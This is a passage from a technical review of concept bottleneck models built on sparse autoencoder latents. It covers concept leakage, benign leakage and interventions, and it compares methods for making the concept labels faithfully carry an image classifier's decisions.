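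The accuracy without bird concepts is harder to interpret. The 95.0% and 85.8% on the familiar combinations aren't evidence of leakage, because "forest" and "beach" correctly describe the background there, and the background predicts the class. The overall 60.8% isn't a good guide either. Together with the group figures, it implies that about 78% of the test pictures show landbirds, so a classifier that always answered "landbird" would score higher.

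The average accuracy over the four groups is more informative. A classifier that used only the background would label the same share of waterbirds and landbirds on water as waterbirds. If that share were 80%, it would be right about 80% of the waterbirds and 20% of the landbirds, an average of 50%. Any other share gives the same average, and so does the same calculation on land, so the average over the four groups would always be 50%. The actual average is 59.5%. On water, the classifier labeled 85.8% of waterbirds and 71.5% of landbirds as waterbirds. On land, it did so for 28.8% of waterbirds and 5.0% of landbirds. The five remaining latents must therefore carry some information about the bird.

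That information might not be leakage. "Landing" may respond to birds coming down onto water, in which case its label is accurate and it should have been grouped with the bird concepts. The meaning of "clic" is unclear. But if "beach" fires more strongly when the bird is a gull, its label is incomplete. Pasting different birds onto the same background and recording the five activations would help distinguish these cases.

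The head also wasn't retrained after the edit, so the figures measure how well the existing weights used the remaining latents. A retrained head might extract more information about the bird from them.

### Predicting the effect from leakage scores

If leakage makes interventions unreliable, a measure of leakage should predict how poorly they work. The concepts-task score of Parisini and colleagues does this to some extent. Its correlation with a CBM's shortfall in accuracy when the head receives the true concepts ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for their inter-concept score ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 but was statistically significant in only five of the eight dataset settings.

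These correlations are strong enough to help in choosing between models. But the concepts-task score leaves between 29% and 76% of the variation in the shortfall unexplained, and the correlations are little help in predicting what a particular edit will do. Nobody appears to have tested either score's predictions on an SAE bottleneck.

Parisini and colleagues also warn against treating successful interventions as proof that a model doesn't leak. Their example is the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". An intervention selects the vector that matches the concept's true value. Training includes such interventions, so the model can learn to store more information about the class in the matching vector. Intervening then improves the prediction partly because the selected vector carries this extra information. They found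 this in two of five datasets, including the bird dataset.

A poor response to intervention does not seem enough to prove leakage. If a user corrects one concept but not others that usually occur with it, the head receives a combination that may never have appeared in training. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out that this can hurt performance even when the concept list is complete.

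### The argument over benign leakage

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the usual case against leakage with a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images. The model bases its recommendation on concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode an estimate of whether it has in the score for grade. The concepts then don't fully explain the recommendation to a doctor, and if she corrects the grade, she also changes the estimate. Critics add that such a model may fail when circumstances change, as the Waterbirds classifier did on unfamiliar backgrounds.

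Espinosa Zarlenga replies that most real concept lists are incomplete, so a model without leakage can't be accurate. In that case it is better to control leakage than to remove it. The paper defines benign leakage for models in which each concept's representation has two parts: C̄_i, which an intervention changes, and a residual R_i, which it leaves alone. With R for all the residuals together, the first condition is sufficiency:

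I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The residuals should hold nearly everything that the input X reveals about the class and the true concepts C do not. The second condition is localization:

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C₋ᵢ)

where −i means all concepts except i. What a concept contributes to predicting the class should sit in the part that an intervention changes.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

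L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ]

This is the average classification error after every concept has been set to its true value. With a cross-entropy loss and the best possible head, it equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training can't change H(Y | C), so it can reduce the error only by increasing the information in the residuals, up to the limit in the first condition. The objective doesn't directly enforce localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a corrected concept is simpler than storing a second copy of it elsewhere.

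The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, a hybrid CBM, had 500 extra units that no concept annotation constrained. It reached 73.3% accuracy on species, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM, and predicted the concepts almost as well (a mean AUC of 0.937 against 0.939). Large hybrid CBMs hardly responded to corrections without the added term, but with it their accuracy rose as more concepts were corrected.

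Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the units with the five largest weights for each species in each model's head. The hybrid model and the independent CBM had an average of 4.31 of these units in common. The overlap was 4.45 between two independent CBMs trained from different random starts, and only 2.01 for a hybrid model without the added term. By the usual measures, the leaky model therefore seems to use the named concepts in much the same way as a model with little leakage.

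### How far the defence applies to sparse autoencoders

Espinosa Zarlenga sees localization as a formal version of monosemanticity, the aim that each SAE latent respond to one concept. On this view, steering a language model by changing such a latent is a form of benign leakage, because the edit changes one concept and leaves other useful information in place. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the case for benign leakage is strongest for bottlenecks built on large pretrained models, citing Rao and colleagues' work as an example. These bottlenecks have incomplete concept lists, and their scores encode far more than the listed concepts.

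The description of the problem fits DN-CBM well, but the remedy doesn't transfer easily. L_int requires the true value of every concept for every training image, and an SAE bottleneck has no such annotations. Even with annotations, the SAE is frozen, so training could adapt only the head and couldn't move information into a residual. A latent is also a single number, so no separate part of it survives an intervention. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that leaky models respond well to corrections only if the leaked information isn't overwritten. On animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts, CBMs with single-number scores gained accuracy from the new objective but lost some of it when concepts were corrected.

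The two conditions also do not guarantee safe corrections. Verghese, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let C and U be independent coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the target be C + 10U. The model predicts C with occasional errors. Its residual Z is 1 if U differs from the predicted C and 0 if they match, so the head needs both Z and the predicted C to work out U.

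Suppose C is 1, U is 0 and the model wrongly predicts C as 0. Then Z is 0, and the head correctly infers that U is 0 and outputs 0, when the target is 1. If a user now corrects C to 1, Z is still 0, so the head wrongly infers that U is 1 and outputs 11. The correction has increased the error from 1 to 10. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the damage arbitrarily large, and making errors in predicting C rarer can bring sufficiency arbitrarily close to perfect, while localization still holds exactly.

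This example needs a nonlinear head, but a linear head can have a similar problem. Suppose two latents are both too high by the same amount on some image, and the head subtracts one from the other, so the errors cancel. If a user corrects only the first latent, the error in the second changes the score by its full amount.

Users will rarely correct every concept, so Verghese and colleagues also tested partial corrections on the bird photographs. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts, trained hybrid CBMs on each, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average loss, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. The increases were small, with an average maximum of 0.0054. Adding a training term to penalize corrections that raise the loss cut the share of such orders to 51.4% and the average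 maximum to 0.0004, with almost no change in accuracy.

### Whether a reader can reconstruct the decision

Reliable corrections would address only some of the objections to leakage, because someone who only reads an explanation still wants to know whether the listed concepts produced the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that readers can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts, but argues that this is true of any model with an incomplete concept list, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

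This reply doesn't separate why a bird belongs to its species from why the model gave its answer, and a reader might want either explained. A hard CBM with 22 concepts can't explain the first, and it will often be wrong. But its answer follows from the 22 yes-or-no values and the head's weights, so a reader can reproduce every decision, including the mistakes. The hybrid model can give different answers for two birds with identical values on all 22 concepts. Its extra accuracy comes from information that the list doesn't contain, and a reader can't check whether that information is the shape of the beak or the colour of the sky.

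The overlap between the largest weights doesn't show how much the named concepts affect the predictions, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Measuring that would require deleting the contributions of the unnamed units and counting how many predictions change.

Whether leakage is acceptable therefore depends on what the explanation is for. If a user mainly wants an accurate classifier she can correct, the hybrid model is the better choice, as long as partial corrections are safe. But if an auditor has to show that a diagnosis doesn't depend on the hospital's scanner, a partial explanation could leave out the scanner's influence.

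A hybrid CBM at least keeps its unnamed units separate, so its explanation could include their share of a score. DN-CBM gives every latent a word, so when "gull" fires less because the bird is in a forest, the explanation shows a smaller contribution from "gull" but not that the forest caused the drop.

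## Rebuilding the bottleneck so that the labels carry the decision

In the "gull" example, the number that the head receives already includes the forest's effect. Showing fewer concepts or choosing better words doesn't change that number, so a repair has to change the scores themselves. Some researchers relearn the scores from annotations. Others rewrite the backbone's activation in words, keep only a few latents, supervise some of them, or penalize whatever a score contains beyond its label.

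### Learning the concepts again from annotations

M-CBM, which De Santis and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, uses an SAE only to propose concepts. Because the latents' names are only hypotheses, a new layer learns scores that match the names, and the head uses those scores instead of the latents.

The method fits an SAE to the final activations of a network already trained on the task, using 512 latents for birds, 512 for skin lesions and 8,192 for ImageNet. It drops latents that fire rarely or never. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, then names each remaining latent from ten pictures that activate it strongly and ten that don't activate it. Half of the non-activating pictures closely resemble activating ones, so a good name has to capture a fine difference. The prompt forbids class names. Merging latents with nearly identical names leaves 278 concepts for birds, 73 for lesions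 and 2,648 for ImageNet.

GPT-4.1 next labels each concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 pictures. About half of these pictures activate the concept's latent strongly, and the rest don't activate it. De Santis and colleagues spread both halves over the classes so that a concept doesn't become a proxy for one class. GPT-4.1 receives the pictures in grids of 25, along with a reference grid of the 25 that activate the latent most.

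A linear layer on the network's activations then learns to predict these judgements, and a sparse head learns to predict the class from that layer's outputs. The finished classifier does not use the SAE.

| Images | Unrestricted network | M-CBM, NCC of 5 | M-CBM, average over six limits | Concept ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 0.90 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 0.81 |
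| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 0.89 |

At the strictest limit, M-CBM loses three points of accuracy on birds, four on ImageNet and nearly seven on lesions. Its explanations look much better than DN-CBM's. For the great grey shrike that DN-CBM got wrong, the largest contribution comes from "black mask across eyes". For the melanoma that DN-CBM attributed to "magnesium" and "ted", the largest contribution comes from irregular dark blotches with asymmetric borders.

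The last column gives the chance that a picture with a concept gets a higher score for it than a picture without it. GPT-4.1 also supplied the test labels, so its consistent mistakes count as correct. In a separate check against human labels for 293 bird attributes, its judgements matched the human labels 69.5% of the time when it saw pictures in grids and 74.0% when it saw them one at a time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from mistakes in the human labels, each made by one non-expert. Annotation with grids costs about $0.14 per concept, or $370 for ImageNet. Showing the pictures one at a time would raise the ImageNet cost to $9,250.

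The reference pictures could also bring back information that a latent's name leaves out. If a latent named "striped belly" also responds to forests, its reference pictures will contain forests, and GPT-4.1 might mark forests as striped bellies. To test for this, De Santis and colleagues replaced five of the 25 reference pictures with pictures of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly reported the concept in 23.2% of pictures that had the other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary pictures without the concept. The difference isn't statistically significant, but each of the 293 batches contained only one picture with the other attribute, too few to rule out a small effect.

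### What the relearned scores still carry

Relearning mainly corrects mismatches between a concept's label and the pictures on which its latent fires. It does less to prevent leakage through the size of the scores, because the head still receives real-valued logits. A concept can have a perfect ROC-AUC while its score varies freely among the pictures that contain it, and the head can use that variation. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains, citing their results with random names.

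The head also receives standardized logits, which makes the explanations harder to read. Suppose a concept's logits average −4 with a standard deviation of 2. If a picture has a logit of −3, the concept layer assigns only about a 5% probability that the concept is present. After standardization the score is +0.5, so with a positive weight the concept counts in favour of the class, and the explanation lists it as if it were present.

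A test with a weaker annotator suggests that the bird classifier depends little on accurate concepts. De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, and got 195 bird concepts instead of 278. The concepts' ROC-AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.74, measured against the new annotator's own labels. Average accuracy over the six limits hardly changed, from 74.2% to 74.0%, and at an NCC of 5 it fell from 73.7% to 71.4%. On ImageNet, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the bird and lesion tasks may be more prone to leakage because separating fewer classes takes less information.

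M-CBM makes leakage easier to measure because the annotator that produced its labels can label more pictures. Each concept has labels for only about 1,000 pictures, so few pictures are labeled for every concept. Judging all 278 concepts on the roughly 5,800 bird test pictures would cost about $230 at the same rate. One could then apply Makonnen and colleagues' leakage estimate to the complete labels.

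### Rewriting the activation in words

*Concepts from Representations* describes PCBM-ReD, a model from January 2026 that also uses an SAE to find candidate concepts. A vision-language model describes the pictures that activate each latent most strongly, and a language model turns the descriptions into short phrases. The language model then scores the phrases and discards those that describe a likely shortcut, such as the background, those that describe something that isn't visible, and those that don't help to distinguish classes.

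From here on, the method works with the phrases and no longer with the latents. CLIP's text network gives each phrase a vector c_j. A greedy search picks phrases whose vectors together rebuild the training pictures' activations as closely as possible, skipping any phrase whose vector is a combination of those already chosen. For each picture, an algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit then writes the activation as a sum of a few phrase vectors:

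a = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_m c_m + ε

PCBM-ReD starts with the phrase whose vector best matches the activation. It then repeatedly adds the phrase that best matches what is left over, refitting all the coefficients after each addition. It discards the final remainder ε and trains a linear classifier on the rebuilt activation. If the classifier's weights for a class are v, phrase j, with coefficient w_j and vector c_j, contributes w_j (v · c_j) to that class's score, so the coefficients serve as concept scores.

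PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 87.4% for a linear probe. It also avoids one source of wrong labels in DN-CBM, because the vector each concept adds is exactly CLIP's vector for its phrase, not just close to it.

However, the coefficient may not reflect how well the phrase fits the picture. Suppose the activation is (0.4, 0.6), "striped" has the vector (1, 0) and "black and white" has the vector (0.8, 0.6). With "striped" alone on the list, its coefficient is 0.4. With both phrases, the exact solution is 1 for "black and white" and −0.4 for "striped". The picture still matches "striped" to the same degree, but its coefficient is now negative because "black and white" contributes 0.8 in the direction of "striped", where the activation has only 0.4.

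The coefficients are therefore coordinates of the activation, and the classifier is a linear probe on a rebuilt activation. CLIP can classify pictures without any training on the task by comparing them with the names of the classes. On all 11 datasets, its accuracy with the rebuilt activations was within 0.3 points of its accuracy with the originals, which shows how much the rebuilding preserves. The coefficients can carry information about the class that the phrases don't express, just as the latents' magnitudes do.

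The paper also reports a study in which 39 volunteers rated whether the listed concepts were visible, fitted the picture and had a causal link to the class. PCBM-ReD scored better than both a version without the filtering step and a version whose phrases came from a language model's general knowledge. The volunteers rated only the phrases, so their ratings would be the same even if the coefficients carried a lot of other information. A more direct test of leakage would run the same search on random phrases and compare the accuracy with PCBM-ReD's, using the same number of phrases per picture.

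### Keeping only a few latents

AnyBottle, from October 2026, keeps the latents' own activations but selects far fewer of them. Stammer and colleagues first train a teacher, a small unrestricted network that predicts the class from the backbone's activations. They then add latents one at a time. In each round, they take the pictures on which the current latents explain the teacher's output worst, find the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the current head, and consider the latents that fire there. Each candidate gets the score

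s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists the latent's values on all pictures and R is the part of the teacher's output that the current latents leave unexplained. The highest score wins. The rounds end when the head is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

This score depends on activation magnitudes, so it can favour a leaky latent. Suppose the unexplained part is +1 for a zebra and −1 for a tiger. The latent labelled "striped", which fires at 0.9 on the zebra and 0.4 on the tiger, scores 0.5/√0.97, or about 0.51. A latent that fires equally on both scores 0, and one that fires only on the zebra scores 1. AnyBottle therefore selects a latent that separates the classes by whether it fires if one is available, but it will select "striped" if no other latent in the SAE scores higher.

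Stammer and colleagues also report a version with binary latents, an exception to the earlier observation that nobody has compared binarized and real-valued latents in an SAE bottleneck for images. The gaps below are percentage-point differences from the teacher's accuracy.

| Task | Classes | Latents, real-valued | Latents, binary | Gap, real-valued | Gap, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (easy ImageNet classes) | 10 | 34 | 90 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
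| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | 89 | −1.8 | +0.3 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | 141 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | 79 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | 335 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | 465 | −2.2 | −4.6 |

On average, the binary version uses 200 latents instead of 145 and is half a point less accurate. Magnitudes therefore help, but the firing patterns of additional latents can largely replace them. Because AnyBottle selects latents separately for each version, the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a fixed set of latents would lose without magnitudes. It also doesn't show whether the magnitudes carried leaked information or legitimate information about the degree to which a concept was present.

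According to Stammer and colleagues, leakage is bounded because each concept has a single non-negative value, and binary values can reduce it further. The zebra example also has a single non-negative value per concept, yet it leaks everything the classifier needs. Binary values do impose a strict limit of K bits for K latents, but that limit is at least 79 bits in each of these tasks, and identifying one of 102 flowers takes fewer than seven.

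Fine-tuning the SAE before selecting latents, an optional step, may even add leakage. Stammer and colleagues fine-tune it so that the teacher gives the same output for a rebuilt activation as for the original. On skin lesions, this narrowed the gap to the teacher from 12.4 points to 2.2, but it also lets the latents adapt to the classes, as joint training does with a CBM's concepts. The gap may instead have narrowed because the fine-tuned latents are better concepts for skin lesions, but accuracy alone isn't enough to establish that.

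Having few latents does make careful naming practical. AnyBottle uses an automated agent that can generate or edit pictures to test what makes a latent fire, which would be impractical for thousands of latents. The agent still makes mistakes. On Imagenette, it named one latent after the nozzle of a petrol pump, but the latent also fires on what appear to be the handles of chainsaws, another of the ten classes. A person checking 34 latents has a reasonable chance of noticing this.

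A test on text measures more directly how much the labels explain. One language model describes a latent from the documents that activate it most, and another uses that description to predict the latent's activation on new documents. For the latents that AnyBottle selected with a trained teacher, the correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.47 on news articles and 0.53 on medical abstracts. The predictions therefore explain only about 22% and 28% of the variation in activation, the squares of those correlations. The head receives all of the unexplained variation, but this isn't necessarily leakage, because the second model also makes mistakes and some of the variation may have nothing to do with the class.

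Stammer and colleagues also warn that the selected latents will reproduce any shortcut the teacher uses. If the teacher recognizes a lesion by the ruler next to it, AnyBottle will look for a latent that responds to rulers. That wouldn't be leakage if the latent's label were "ruler", and a short list of latents would make the shortcut easy to see.

### Supervising some of the latents

Both selection methods depend on what the SAE has learned. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 latents for CLIP on ImageNet pictures, but found that it had no latent for 27% to 45% of the concepts on two lists made for ImageNet.

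They also scored every latent on interpretability and steerability. Interpretability measures how closely a latent's activations follow CLIP's scores for some word, which becomes the latent's label. Steerability measures whether the latent has the effect its label suggests. To test this, they set the latent to a high value on a blank picture and gave the rebuilt activation to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They then compared LLaVA's one-word answer with the label. Only 19% of latents were above average on both scores. A latent labelled "file cabinet", for example, made LLaVA answer "fax".

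The proposed repair, CB-SAE, deletes the latents with the lowest combined scores, keeps 30,000, and adds a unit for each wanted concept that the remaining latents lack. The new units are trained to match CLIP's scores for those concepts and to restore the reconstruction accuracy lost by deleting latents. Another objective trains only the decoder, so that re-encoding a reconstructed activation recovers the right concepts.

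Average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the increase came from deleting latents, since the kept latents alone average 0.238. The new units score 0.323 but are slightly less steerable than the kept latents (0.231 against 0.263).

Kulkarni and colleagues tested CB-SAE by steering text and image generation, not by classifying images, so its effect on leakage is unknown. A classification head trained on it could still use the 30,000 kept latents, whose labels come from the same kind of after-the-fact matching as before. The new units have labels from the start, but they are trained to match CLIP's graded score for a phrase, so they also learn anything else that affects that score, such as a typical background.

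*CONCEPT-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supervises both whether a concept is present and where it is. A vision-language model labels whether a picture contains a concept such as a beard, and a segmentation model marks its region. A first module learns to predict a score and a region for each concept from the activations of one layer of an image classifier. Its weights then stay fixed while a second module learns to rebuild those activations from the predictions. Finally, unsupervised free units learn to rebuild the part of the activations that the concepts couldn't.

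The concept units finish training before reconstruction begins, which removes one source of leakage. If they trained together with the free units, they could lower the reconstruction error by storing information unrelated to their labels. The supervised concept units can still leak, because the score is a probability and the region has a size and shape that the word "beard" doesn't convey.

Ding and colleagues tested how well the concepts stay separate from the background by rebuilding portraits from facial concepts alone and dividing the error on the background by the error on the face. At three layers of a small network, the ratio was between 1.40 and 1.47, compared with 0.98 to 1.02 for a concept embedding model. The supervised concepts therefore preserve the face better relative to the background than the embedding model does. The ratio doesn't measure how much of the background they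 still contain, since that also depends on how much the two regions vary in the first place.

The free units are similar to the unnamed units of Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBM, so a classifier could likewise report their share of each decision. It could also exclude them from the head's input, at the expense of accuracy.

### Penalizing information beyond the label

Unlike these methods, the minimal concept bottleneck model of Almudévar and colleagues directly penalizes a score for containing more information than its label. Let Z_j be the score for concept j, C_j the concept's true value and X the input image. The aim is to minimize I(Z_j; X | C_j), so that someone who already knows whether the concept is present learns nothing more about the image from its score.

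This quantity is hard to compute, but it can't exceed

E[ D_KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) ) ]

where p is the distribution of the score for a given picture, q is a distribution that depends only on the concept's true value, and D_KL measures how far apart the two are. Almudévar and colleagues use normal distributions with the same fixed spread for both. The bound then becomes, up to a constant factor, the average squared distance between the network's output f_j(x) and a target value g(c_j). The full objective is to minimize

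L_Y + β Σ_j L_C,j + γ Σ_j (f_j(x) − g(c_j))²

The first two terms are the class and concept errors of an ordinary CBM. The third pulls each score towards +3 if its concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs small differences between them but rarely turns a +3 into a −3.

The table uses the same measure of extra information as their comparison with hard CBMs. The measure is the fraction by which the scores reduce uncertainty about class-relevant properties missing from the concept list.

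| Images | Extra information, ordinary CBM | Extra information, strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary CBM | Accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Rendered rooms | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two sets of rendered pictures, the penalty lowers accuracy about as much as rounding does, but it removes the extra information from the scores themselves, which rounding doesn't do. The penalty lowers concept accuracy only slightly (from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds). On CIFAR-10 and birds, models with a weak or medium penalty responded better to corrections than the alternatives did.

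It works much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, almost all of the extra information remains. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the backbone may not be powerful enough for such varied pictures. Uncertain concepts could also contribute. The CIFAR-10 models get about 15% of the concepts wrong, and when a network can't determine whether a concept is present, it produces scores between the two targets, which carry some information about the picture.

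A weak penalty can also look more successful than it is. On the rendered objects, it cut the extra information from 28.1% to 10.7%, but accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 92.7%. The extra information that remained, about 38% of the original amount, was enough to preserve most of the accuracy that depended on extra information.

### What the penalty would need to work on latents

As published, the penalty needs concept annotations and trainable scores, and an SAE bottleneck has neither. M-CBM's procedure could supply the annotations. At $0.14 per concept, 1,000 judgements for each of DN-CBM's 8,192 latents would cost about $1,150. Training could then apply the penalty only to the judged pairs, as M-CBM does with its concept error.

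The penalty would be simple to add to M-CBM, but it might have limited effect because the concept layer is a linear function of frozen activations. If two pictures of striped animals differ along the direction that the "striped" score measures, their scores will differ too. Training can change the direction to reduce such differences, but there may be no direction that keeps them small and still detects stripes. A deeper concept layer, or a backbone trained along with the concept layer, would make the penalty easier to satisfy.

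One could instead retrain the SAE with the penalty, using zero as the target when a label is false and a fixed positive value when it is true, but this conflicts with reconstruction. Suppose an accurate reconstruction needs the "striped" latent at 0.9 for zebras and 0.4 for tigers. If the penalty holds it at 0.4 for both, the reconstructed zebra activation lacks 0.5 of that dictionary vector. The SAE can recover the difference with a second latent that fires at 0.5 on zebras and stays at zero on tigers. Something similar may have happened in the binary coders of Quirke and colleagues, where frequently firing latents without a clear meaning seemed to encode information that the weak activations had carried.

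Whether the second latent is an improvement depends on what people can see in the pictures. If zebras have bolder stripes, an annotator could label the latent "bold stripes", and explanations would then include the difference that the head uses. If the latent responds to grassland or to nothing recognizable, it belongs with the free units, and the designer must decide whether to let the head use it.
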